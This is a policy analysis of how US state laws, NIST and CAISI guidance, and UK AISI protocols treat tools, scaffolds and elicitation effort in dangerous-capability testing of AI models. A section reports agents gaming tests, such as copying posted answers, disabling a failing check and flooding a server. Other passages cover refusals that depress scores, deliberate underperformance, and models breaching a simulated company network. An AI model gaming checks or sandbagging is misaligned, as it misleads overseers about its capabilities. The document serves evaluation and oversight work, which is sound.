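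According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the final bill would also have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. Those records would have had to include the tools and token budget, because nobody could repeat an agent test without them. Each year, developers would have had to re-evaluate their models' capabilities and safeguards and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm.

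SB 1047 still listed no tools and set no minimum level of effort. A court would have had to decide what reasonable care meant for a scaffold that didn't exist when the tests took place.

### New York's first version

New York's legislature passed a bill with a similar testing duty in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required a large developer to have a safety protocol that described its testing procedure in detail. The procedure had to evaluate whether the model itself posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and whether the risk would increase if someone misused the model, modified it, ran it "with increased computational resources" or combined it with other software.

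The bill's phrase about computational resources covered inference compute, which SB 1047's list of modifications didn't include. A developer that tested with 2 million tokens per task, for example, would have had to consider what the model could do with 50 million. The bill didn't specify how large an increase to consider, so the developer would have had to choose a limit.

As in SB 1047, the developer had to keep test records that others could use to repeat the procedure, and it couldn't deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to review its protocol every year to account for changes in its models' capabilities and in industry practice.

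Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. If another person inflicted the harm, the developer was responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could have prevented or reduced the harm by reasonable means. For an outsider's scaffold, much would have depended on whether the developer could have foreseen it.

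| Point | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | SB 53, in force | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later changes that tests must consider | Fine-tuning, tools, data, removed safeguards, other software | Misuse, modification, more computing power, other software | None specified | None specified |
| Information about tests | Records that allow others to repeat them | Records that allow others to repeat them | Published summaries | Published summaries |
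| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Review | Yearly, including the models' capabilities | Yearly review of the protocol | Yearly review of the framework; new report for substantially modified models | Same as SB 53 |
| Highest penalty | 10% of compute cost, then 30% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The penalty figures for SB 1047 come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. It also lists the removal of "testing disclosure requirements" among the changes that made SB 53 narrower.

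### What New York kept

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after lawmakers agreed to amend it, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The March 2026 amendment replaced the original article with one based largely on SB 53. It dropped the duties to test for modification, more computing power and combination with other software, as well as the requirement for replicable records and the ban on risky releases.

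The parts of New York's RAISE Act that survived amendment mostly concern matters other than testing. Developers still have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. The penalty is still higher for repeat violations, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the penalties for first and repeat violations both fell by 90%.

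The new text (New York State Senate, 2026) has the same definitions of "deploy" and catastrophic risk as California's, the same way of counting training compute, and the same undefined "substantially modified" trigger. But New York requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject in its framework, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. A sentence promising appropriate evaluations might satisfy California, but it would be hard to call that a detailed account of how a company assesses its thresholds. A company that publishes one framework for both states will have to meet the New York wording from 1 January 2027.

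### What New York's regulator may add

The amended act creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which already regulates banks and insurers. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office and pay a share of its costs. The statement covers ownership and contact details, so it won't include information about tests.

The office's power to make rules matters more. It may adopt rules to implement the act and consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The act's non-exhaustive examples include providing information after an incident and sending frameworks to the office. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the authority broad.

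The office could use this power to require developers to publish the tools, scaffold, token budget and number of attempts used for each result. That would be a reporting requirement, and it would help outsiders compare tests. The office could probably also explain what "in detail" means for the assessment of thresholds.

The office would have a weaker legal case for prescribing the tests themselves, because the act requires developers to describe their methods and gives the office no express power to choose methods for them. A rule that defined "substantially modified" to include new tools would face a similar objection, because the act leaves each large developer to explain how it decides what counts. The office could argue that the rule only implemented the trigger, but a developer could reasonably argue that it contradicted the act.

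The office's first annual report is due from January 2028. It must include any changes to the law that the office recommends, so the office could use the report to ask the legislature for the powers it lacks.

### Why the testing duties disappeared

In a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, Governor Hochul objected that the original RAISE Act would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The complaint has some basis, because developers would have had to decide for themselves what counted as an unreasonable risk or an appropriate safeguard, and could have faced penalties of up to $30 million if a court disagreed. Matching California's law also spares companies from having to meet two different sets of duties.

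However, the amendment made the law less specific about tools and later enhancements by deleting the named changes that testers had to consider. Lawmakers could have addressed the governor's objection by defining those terms more precisely, but they removed the duties instead.

California's legislature explained its lighter approach in SB 53. It wanted to balance AI's benefits against its risks, avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and increase transparency. It acknowledged that safety would still depend partly on developers taking due care.

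Test methods go out of date, which is another argument for leaving them out of a statute. A 2023 law that prescribed the best scaffold of the time would now require a poor test. But neither of the earlier bills prescribed a scaffold; they named kinds of change, such as access to tools or more computing power, which would still make sense today.

The legislature's own findings also support the critics' case. In them, the legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" because some developers weren't providing consistent information. If every large developer defines its own thresholds and trigger for a new report, the reports won't be standardised. Abraham and Bucknall's objection to vague triggers in the EU Code applies even more strongly here, since the Code at least gives Signatories five examples of when to update a Model Report.

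### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress could override both laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would block state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft would also put existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

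The draft's chances looked poor in late September, when News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections concerned electricity costs.

SB 53 states that it doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, and a federal statute would prevail over New York's act even without such a clause. If Congress preempted state laws on frontier models, the two states could no longer penalise developers for failing to follow the testing practices described in their published frameworks.

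State agencies in California and New York may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of their own if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. This option doesn't cover frameworks or transparency reports, so a developer can't use it to replace the state duties that affect testing.

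## What does the United States federal government ask for?

No federal law specifies which tools developers must give a model in a safety test. The government's advice comes mainly from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. Since the summer of 2026, the government has also had a voluntary framework for testing new models before release, but it has refused to disclose key documents about the framework.

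### The reporting duty of 2023

Developers briefly had a federal duty to report their tests. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies developing the largest models to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of the model weights and the results of their *red-team* tests, in which testers look for dangerous abilities and ways around safeguards. The interim threshold for reporting was 10²⁶ training operations, a figure California and New York later adopted.

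The order applied to *dual-use foundation models*. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces the definition, which included models that "could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at dangerous tasks, even if the developer had added safeguards. A developer therefore couldn't exclude a model just because the released version was harmless. The definition didn't specify whether connecting a tool counted as modifying the model.

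The order also required NIST to write guidelines for red-team tests. When the Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in 2024, METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, recommended that the rules refer to NIST's draft guidelines on misuse. This would have given companies a reason to follow the otherwise voluntary guidelines. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalised the rules.

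### How hard evaluators should try

NIST published the second draft of its misuse guidelines, known as NIST AI 800-1, five days before the revocation. The US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST that the government renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later in 2025, wrote the draft. It covers only deliberate misuse, so unlike the EU Code it doesn't deal with models that escape human control. Developers may use methods other than those in the draft.

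The advice on elicitation is in Practice 4.1. Evaluators should test a model during training, after training and again once it is part of a downstream system, such as an agent. They should maximise its performance by adjusting prompts, scaffolding or fine-tuning, or by "other means". If an attacker could put in more effort or resources than the evaluators did, the evaluators should account for that gap when they interpret the results.

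An instruction to maximise performance has no stopping point if taken literally, because a tester can always try another scaffold or buy more tokens. The advice about the gap makes the instruction workable, because it lets a team stop after three weeks, provided the team treats its result as what three weeks of work could achieve and not as the model's limit.

The EU Code is stricter, since a Signatory has to match the elicitation ability of the relevant attackers. An evaluator following NIST can have less elicitation ability than the attacker, as long as the conclusions allow for the difference. NIST's approach is more realistic for attackers such as foreign intelligence services, whom few companies could match, but it is also easier to abuse, because Practice 4.1 doesn't explain how to account for a gap. One team might test at several token budgets and project the trend up to what a criminal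 group could afford, while another might write that determined attackers could do somewhat better and leave its conclusion unchanged.

Practice 4.2, on testing safeguards, is more practical. If a red team has less time, money or expertise than the attacker, the developer can compensate by giving the team extra access to the model or splitting a hard task into easier parts. Evaluators could also use this method for capability tests. For example, a team that has two weeks to imitate a group with six months could start the agent inside the target network, so it doesn't have to break in first.

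Practice 4.1 also suggests starting with cheap automated tests and moving to expensive ones if the results are inconclusive or worrying. This saves money, but the cheap tests are often run without tools, so a low score is good evidence of safety only if adding tools wouldn't have changed the score.

The draft recommends keeping a description of each evaluation that is detailed enough for someone else to reproduce it. Its examples of what to record include prompts and inference parameters but not tools, although nobody could reproduce an agent test without knowing which tools the agent had.

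### Tests with and without tools

Appendix C of the draft describes six kinds of test environment.

| Environment | What the model works with | An example from the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Fixed prompts only | Widely used public benchmarks |
| Questions and answers with tools | Fixed prompts, plus a workspace or specialist software | Biology questions with bioinformatics tools |
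| Computer environment | A command line, code interpreters and a text editor | Trying to compromise a remote server |
| Human interaction | Messages from people, sometimes with tools as well | A biosecurity expert plays a malicious user |
| Physical environment | Equipment it controls, or a person who follows its advice | Flying a drone around obstacles |
| Simulated environment | An imitation of a real setting | Advising someone in a virtual-reality laboratory |

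NIST says that adding tools to a question-and-answer test "may provide a better indication of system performance under realistic conditions". It doesn't specify which environment suits which risk. The computer environment is the obvious choice for hacking. The choice is harder for biological weapons, because the greatest danger may come from a model that advises somebody in a laboratory. According to the appendix, people and models often can't divide such work neatly, so only testing them together gives a directly meaningful result.

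The appendix also distinguishes tests that measure how dangerous a model is from tests that only compare models. If a model finds and exploits weaknesses in real software, that may be direct evidence of what an attacker could do with it. Scores on hacking puzzles are better suited to showing whether a new model is more useful to attackers than an older one. An evaluator who uses puzzles to decide whether a model is safe therefore also needs evidence of how dangerous the older model is.

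Appendix D, on chemical and biological risks, describes three example attackers outside government: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. Evaluators can assess each attacker's ability to use a model, including by developing tools, fine-tuning on private data, stealing the weights and getting around safeguards. The EU Code doesn't break down an attacker's elicitation ability this way, so a Signatory could use NIST's list to write its scenarios. The profiles don't include a budget in money or tokens.

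### Later improvements and other companies' tools

Practice 5.3 suggests leaving a margin of safety when deciding whether to release a model. The margin could allow for attackers who learn after release how to misuse the model, augment it or get around its safeguards. It should be larger for risks that are more severe or less certain. The draft doesn't suggest a size, and it only asks developers to "consider" a margin, so a developer that considered one and decided against it would still have followed the advice.

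NIST advises developers to monitor for misuse after release. The EU Code asks Signatories to monitor capabilities as well. This matters when somebody publishes a better scaffold, because a developer that searches its logs only for attacks may find none even though its customers' agents have become much better at hacking. None of NIST's practices lists a new tool or scaffold as a reason to test again. The closest is general advice to update evaluations as the science advances, and to update risk estimates when changes in the wider world make harm more or less likely.

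The draft also advises companies that build on another developer's model. These companies rarely have to test for systemic risk under the EU's AI Act. The draft says they can start with the original developer's information and, if necessary, review all the guidelines, paying particular attention to the objectives on safeguards and on monitoring. It doesn't single out the separate objective of measuring risk, so a company that connects a model to a powerful new tool could easily conclude that someone else is responsible for testing the combination.

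### What changed between the drafts

The first draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, published in July 2024, asked less of testers in some respects and more in others.

| Point | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort in capability tests | Test systems "reasonably optimized" for the task | Maximise performance |
| Attacker's assumed access in those tests | The weights, and the ability to connect other tools | Not specified |
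| Tests inside downstream systems | Not mentioned in Practice 4.1 | Recommended in Practice 4.1 |
| How long red-team results apply | Testers define the period | No period |
| Margin of safety | Between the estimated risk and the risk the organisation will tolerate | Between the estimated risk and the expected real-world risk |
| Evaluations to publish | Those before release | Those before and after release |

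The second draft is stricter because it replaces reasonable effort with maximum effort. But the first draft was clearer that testers should imagine someone who has the weights and can connect the model to other tools, so even a developer that sells a model only through a chat window would have had to test it with tools. Under the second draft, that developer could argue that it only has to maximise performance within the chat window, although the reference to "other means" weakens that argument.

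The time period is probably the more serious omission for post-release enhancements. The first draft told testers to state how long their red-team results were meant to apply, and to assume that attackers would have any information about using the model that became public in that time. A team whose results were meant to last a year would have had to consider a year's worth of new scaffolds and tricks. The second draft asks testers to consider only information that may become public about how to get around safeguards. Without an end date, a result can stay in use long after better tools have made it outdated.

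In the earlier example, a company won't release a model with a success rate above 20%. If its latest model scores 12%, the first draft's margin is the eight points between the score and the limit. Under the second draft, the margin is instead the company's estimate of how much better real attackers might do than its testers. If the company estimates ten points, the real figure would be 22%, above the limit. This allows for later tools more directly, but nobody knows how to make such an estimate reliably.

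In September 2024, METR suggested that NIST expand its guidance on elicitation and robust safeguards. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, responded to the first draft by asking NIST to consider "available affordances", a term the EU Code also uses. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) wanted NIST to give technical guidance where it existed and to label the other practices "aspirational".

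NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* says the second draft drew on comments from more than 70 experts. It lists the main changes, including a new appendix on measurement, appendices on particular risks, and more advice for open models. METR got part of what it wanted, since Appendix C is much more detailed than anything in the first draft. But Practice 4.1 still covers elicitation in two sentences, and neither explains how to choose a scaffold or when to stop adding tokens.

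NIST accepted comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025 but appears never to have finalised it. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) still cited it as the second public draft a year after it was published. The request defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives it tools. It asks how security risks vary with the scaffold and tools, and what information model developers should give the companies that build agents. Useful answers could help builders who don't know how a model behaves with tools, a problem that builders in the EU also face. The request excludes the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks and refers to 800-1 for that.

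### Settings and reports in NIST AI 800-2

CAISI's second set of guidelines, NIST AI 800-2, covers *automated benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks that a computer can run and score. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first draft on 30 January 2026. It describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary, and applies them to language models and agents. The draft is mainly for technical staff who run tests, but buyers who rely on the results can use it too.

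The NIST draft emphasises documenting the settings of each test, according to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which researchers at Princeton University submitted in March. One setting is the number of attempts at each task, which the EU Code and the state laws leave open. The draft presents this choice mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, so two careful teams can still choose different numbers and get different results.

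Four principles guide the choice of settings: comparability of scores across models, external validity (testing in conditions close to real use), controlling costs, and optimising performance. These principles sometimes conflict. For example, giving every model the same simple scaffold makes their scores comparable but may not bring out the best performance of any of them.

Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft connects cost control with the concern that greater reasoning effort can inflate a model's score. This concern makes sense for a company choosing a model to buy, because a high score is misleading if it takes more computing than the company will pay for. It makes less sense in a safety test, where the higher score is the relevant one if an attacker can afford the extra computing.

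The draft also asks evaluators to report their uncertainty and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark measured. In their comment, the Princeton researchers argue that evaluations of agents need to go further. They draw on tests of 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, in which the same agent often succeeded at a task in one run and failed in the next under identical conditions. The researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement instead of an optional setting, and they use five runs per task themselves. They also recommend varying the wording of instructions, the format of data and the reliability of tools, which could include making a connection time out.

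Their main concern is whether customers can rely on an agent, but repeated runs matter just as much for assessing danger. Suppose two models each solve half the tasks in a hacking test. The first always solves the same half, while the second has an independent 50% chance of solving each task on every attempt. A single run gives both about the same score. After five runs, the first has solved only 50% of the tasks, but the second has solved about 97% at least once (1 − 0.5⁵), so an attacker who can keep trying would much prefer the second.

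The Princeton researchers also strongly support the draft's suggestion that evaluators release transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. The draft calls this an emerging practice, but the researchers consider it a prerequisite for judging an agent's safety, because a final score doesn't show whether the agent broke a rule during the test. Transcripts would also show outside readers whether a tool had worked properly.

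NIST does not appear to have published a later version of 800-2. In July 2026, a guide from the international network of safety institutes, NAAIMES (2026), still linked to the initial draft. NIST has since issued other drafts. In August, NIST (2026) opened comments on NIST AI 200-2, a general framework for evaluating AI systems. In November, NIST requested comments on a draft about *uplift*, or how much a system improves what people can do (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). By then NIST was calling the centre CAISSI.

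### When agents use their tools to cheat

Tools can also make a model look more capable than it is. Hamin and Edelman of CAISI reported in late 2025 that agents in the centre's tests had used their tools to cheat. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the test works in practice. CAISI used an AI tool to search transcripts of its past tests, and people checked each case of successful cheating.

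Some agents looked up the answers to their tests. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking puzzles, each with a secret string that proves the solver has broken in. Many of the puzzles come from past competitions whose participants posted solutions online. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 used its command line to find one of these solutions and copy the string. In a software repair test, OpenAI's older o3 model downloaded a later version of the program that already contained the fix.

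Other agents fooled the scoring program. In CVE-Bench, an agent has to attack a server through a particular known weakness, and in some tasks it proves its success by making the server stop responding. GPT-4o overwhelmed the server with endless random data, without using the weakness. In the software test, o4-mini disabled a failing check instead of fixing the cause of the failure.

| Test | How agents cheated | Share of logs in which cheating succeeded, at least |
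|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Looking up answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Looking up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Disabling checks | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Overwhelming the server | 4.8% |

Most of these rates are too low to change a decision about safety. The CVE-Bench rate could matter near a threshold, since 4.8 points would lift a model from 16% to just above a 20% limit. The figures are minimums and come from models that are now old. Only the two more recent and capable models, o3 and GPT-5, successfully looked up Cybench answers. Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common.

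Cheating can be hard for evaluators to interpret. An agent that copies an answer from the internet hasn't shown that it could break into a company's network, where there would be no posted answer to copy. An agent that knocks a server offline by flooding it with data hasn't shown the skill being tested either, but it has done something that would matter to a real victim. Deleting that run from the results would correct the score but also remove the record of what the agent did.

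CAISI allowed internet access in the software test because agents needed to install other programs. Smith reports that CAISI's draft guidelines describe internet access as a particularly consequential choice. Cutting it off completely prevents agents from looking up answers but also removes a tool that attackers have. Evaluators could compromise by giving agents local copies of the programs and manuals they need while blocking sites that contain solutions.

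Hamin and Edelman recommend reading transcripts, closing loopholes in the tasks and giving agents clear rules. They also want each benchmark to come with standard expectations about what agents may use and what they may not do, so that results from different evaluators can be compared. For example, the designers of a hacking test could specify that agents may use a command line and install programs but may not search for the puzzle's name.

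This advice can conflict with the instruction in 800-1 to maximise performance. If everyone uses the same tools for three years, scores stay comparable but may fall well below what a skilled user can achieve. An evaluator can avoid the conflict by running two tests, one with the standard tools for comparison and another with the best tools available to judge the danger. Neither CAISI's advice nor the second draft of 800-1 rules this out, though it roughly doubles the work.

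### Testing before release

The federal government has tested models before release since 2024. That August, the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, as was the work that followed. NIST says that 800-2 reflects CAISI's work with leading American AI organisations on evaluating frontier models.

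An executive order of June 2026 called for a broader "voluntary framework". Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) explains that the framework would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised the framework by early August. It covers the hacking ability of advanced American models and came weeks after rogue agents had breached companies.

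Thirty days is close to the 20 business days that the EU Code lists as appropriate for most evaluations, but it is a maximum in the American framework, so a developer that gave the government five days' access would apparently still be within it. If access begins a month before release, the developer may still be working on the product's tools and scaffold, and government testers may have to build their own or test an unfinished version.

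Cooperation with the government is not entirely voluntary in practice. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare regards the result as a licensing system in practice. Developers that have seen a competitor lose its best products for nearly three weeks have a strong reason to cooperate, whatever the order says about licences.

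If the government bases a release decision on a hacking test, the test conditions matter more, because the token budget alone may determine the result. A developer that knows the budget can check whether the result is fair and test its own models the same way, but outsiders cannot do either.

### What is public about the configurations

The government has disclosed some settings from its older tests. In NIST's examples of agents cheating, the agents had a command line and Python in Cybench, and a command line, a file editor and internet access in the software test. CAISI ran 498 software tasks once per model, and varied the number of runs in the two hacking tests. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1. The examples don't include token limits, and they come from tests that CAISI had run for other purposes, not to decide whether to release a model.

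FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the company Scale AI released a new benchmark, DualChem, in October to help government agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. It may make some chemistry tests easier to understand because readers can see which questions testers can ask, but agencies would still have to disclose the tools and computing they allowed.

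Under the 2026 framework, the tests concern hacking, and access can begin up to 30 days before release. The public doesn't know whether the testers use the bare model, the developer's product or a scaffold of their own. It also doesn't know the token budgets, the number of attempts, the tools, the score that would cause concern or any rule about retesting when a model gains new tools.

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. In early November, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director still declined to produce key documents about the AI testing framework.

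Some secrecy is reasonable, because a scaffold that makes a model better at breaking into networks would be useful to criminals. But they would probably gain little from learning that the testers allowed 50 million tokens and ten attempts. In its own draft on benchmarks, NIST encourages evaluators to document their settings and share test details.

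## What do the safety institutes advise on tools and scaffolds?

Government safety institutes have published practical advice on matters that the laws don't specify, such as how to develop a scaffold, or how to tell whether a model failed because it lacks a skill or because a tool was broken. The advice is binding only if a law or contract adopts it.

### UK AISI's elicitation protocol

UK AISI wrote its protocol for its own researchers because elicitation methods were often inconsistent, and a technique that worked for one model or task might not work for another. It has published the protocol, which is a checklist, in the hope that other evaluators will adopt similar practices. The checklist covers prompts, tools, scaffolds, choosing among several answers, and setups in which several copies of a model criticise one another's work.

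Researchers start by measuring a baseline, the model's score before they try to improve it. Suppose a model solves 12% of a set of hacking tasks in a plain loop of reasoning and acting, and 19% after two weeks of work on the scaffold. Without the baseline, researchers couldn't tell whether the work had helped. They also have to decide what type of analysis they are doing, since comparing two scaffolds requires a different design from searching for the highest possible score.

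The next step is a pilot study. With a few cheap runs, the team can discover problems such as ambiguous instructions or a browser that doesn't load before spending its budget on hundreds of long runs.

UK AISI's researchers report negative results as well as positive ones, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat failed work. Regulators could use such records too. If a developer reports a score of 12%, the AI Office can't tell from the number whether the developer tried one scaffold or fifteen. A record of fourteen other scaffolds that did no better would be much stronger evidence than the score alone that the model is near its limit.

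The rest of the checklist depends more on the researchers' skill. They look for gross failures and fix them, check that the model is using its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help, such as asking the model to reason step by step. UK AISI treats the more intuitive parts as evolving norms and has set up a working group on them. These parts would be difficult to turn into law, because a regulator can easily check whether a team ran a pilot study but not whether its prompts were good.

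### Separate tasks for tuning and scoring

The protocol also warns against *data leakage*. In elicitation, this happens when a team improves a scaffold on the same tasks it later uses for the final score. The score is then too high, even if the new scaffold is no better than the old one.

The company in the earlier example won't release a model that succeeds in more than 20% of simulated attacks. Suppose its model's true success rate is 12%. The team writes ten scaffolds, none of which changes that rate, and runs each once on the same 25 tasks. The model solves three tasks per scaffold on average, but the number varies by chance. With any one scaffold, it has about a 7% chance of solving six or more, which would exceed the limit. The chance that this happens with at least one of the ten is about 52% (1 − 0.93¹⁰).

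If the team keeps the best scaffold and reports its score on those 25 tasks, the model will appear to exceed the limit about half the time. The reported score will average about 23%. The same scaffold would average 12% again on 25 new tasks.

An inflated score in a safety test can make a dangerous model look safe, even though overstating a model's capabilities may seem cautious. Under the EU Code, a Signatory can avoid external testing of a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. If the team tuned its scaffold on the scored tasks only for the older model, that model's score would be too high, and the new model might wrongly qualify. Tuning this way may also have led the team to discard a scaffold that would have worked better on other tasks.

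The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a guide from July 2026, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The network brings together nine countries and the European Union, and was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes when it began in November 2024. Its guide, which is also only advice, suggests dividing the tasks into three groups that don't overlap:

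- two to five tasks for trying things out by hand;
- 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning prompts and other settings;
- 20% to 30% for the final score, which nobody should look at during tuning.

The percentages are a rule of thumb and work badly for small tests. Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that CAISI used, has only 40 tasks. A team might use three for exploration, 28 for tuning and nine for the final score. With nine tasks, a single run can score 11% or 22% but nothing in between, which is too coarse if the limit is 20%. Repeated runs give finer scores, but nine puzzles still cover only a narrow range of skills.

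A simulated company network can't be divided this way, because breaking into it is one long task. The team would have to develop its scaffold on other networks and then use it unchanged on this one.

### Reading the logs

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to search an agent's logs, the records of what it read, wrote and did. Searching them can help testers notice gross failures and fix them. The research team, which included people from UK AISI, CAISI, METR and Princeton, suggests the method to other researchers, but no institute requires it.

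In a worked example, researchers ran agents on all 40 Cybench puzzles ten times each (400 attempts). The agents worked in a simple loop of reasoning and acting, with a command line, Python and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and could submit any number of answers. The scores were unexpectedly low, so the researchers read some of the failed attempts. In several, the agent had declined a key step as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway. Refusals therefore explained at least part of the low scores, which would have been a poor guide to what the agents could do with their safeguards removed.

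The researchers then searched the logs for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". This found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in different ways and some clear refusals contained none of the words. Evaluators can instead have a second language model read the logs. Dubois and colleagues find this promising for obvious signs, such as an agent openly planning to cheat the scoring program, but less so for subtle ones. They want people to check the results.

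Problems with tools are often easier to find. An error message such as "command not found" may mean the testers forgot to install a program. Dubois and colleagues also recommend reading attempts that ran out of tokens or came close to the step limit, and cases where a model solved a hard task but failed an easier one. They advise dealing with problems in the test environment first, because these can distort any conclusion about the model.

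Researchers need to know how a test worked before they interpret its log. The paper lists the details they need: the scoring, the model's settings, the scaffold, the available tools and what the agent was told. In the worked example, these details fit into a five-row table. The Code requires a Model Report to describe only how testers elicited the model's capabilities, but the AI Office could ask for the same five rows.

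Some faults can lower a model's scores without producing an error message. For example, a company that hosts a model for others may store its weights less precisely to save money, or limit how much text the model can read at once. The International Network recommends running a few tasks first and comparing the results with the developer's published scores. A large difference is a reason to investigate before spending more.

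Log analysis is much better at showing that a test was too weak than that it was strong enough. If the agent never found a better approach, the log won't show it. A model that deliberately underperforms may also produce a log that looks like a genuine failure.

### Imitating different attackers

The EU Code requires Signatories to match the elicitation ability of the relevant attackers but doesn't specify how to measure that ability. UK AISI distinguishes three ways in which attackers may differ: their technical skill in applying elicitation techniques, their knowledge of the subject, which they need to write good prompts and judge the answers, and their computing power for methods that need a lot of it, such as teams of agents.

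An evaluator could run the same tasks at several levels of effort and state which attacker each level represents. A downloaded scaffold and a small token budget might represent a student, while a custom scaffold, long runs and prompts written by an experienced hacker might represent a criminal group. The report would give a range of scores, such as 5% for the student and 30% for the group, and the Signatory would have to explain why it considered one or the other relevant.

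Knowledge of the subject probably matters less in hacking than in biology, because an attacker soon sees whether an attack worked. Someone following a model's instructions in a laboratory may not discover a mistake for weeks, and may not understand what went wrong. A biology test in which experts choose the best of several answers could therefore overstate what a novice would achieve with the same model.

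UK AISI also thinks elicitation could help with forecasting. If today's model can do a task only with an elaborate scaffold and a large budget, a later model may be able to do it with neither. Such an experiment costs much less than waiting for the next model or training one. UK AISI presents this as a promising idea rather than an established method. It could help evaluators set the EU Code's safety margin, which has no prescribed size. They could use the gap between the plain scaffold and the best one as a first estimate of how much further ordinary users might get within about one model generation.

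The past year gives some reason to be cautious about forecasts in general. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), UK AISI has repeatedly had to revise its forecasts upwards in 2026. It expected its latest practice network to remain difficult for some time, but the network was breached the first time it was used.

### The Zero Energy test

UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, reports the results of tests on three OpenAI models: GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The aim was to find out whether a model can discover and exploit a route into Zero Energy, a well-designed company network with no deliberate weaknesses. The publication is a useful example of how to report a test's configuration, although no rule obliged UK AISI to release it.

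Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The network's Windows computers belong to three separately administered groups, for corporate work, management and research. Each model started on a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing, and had a connection to the network but no login for the company's systems. It had to obtain a scrambled form of the password for the main administrator account in the research group. The testers told the model only its objective.

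GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

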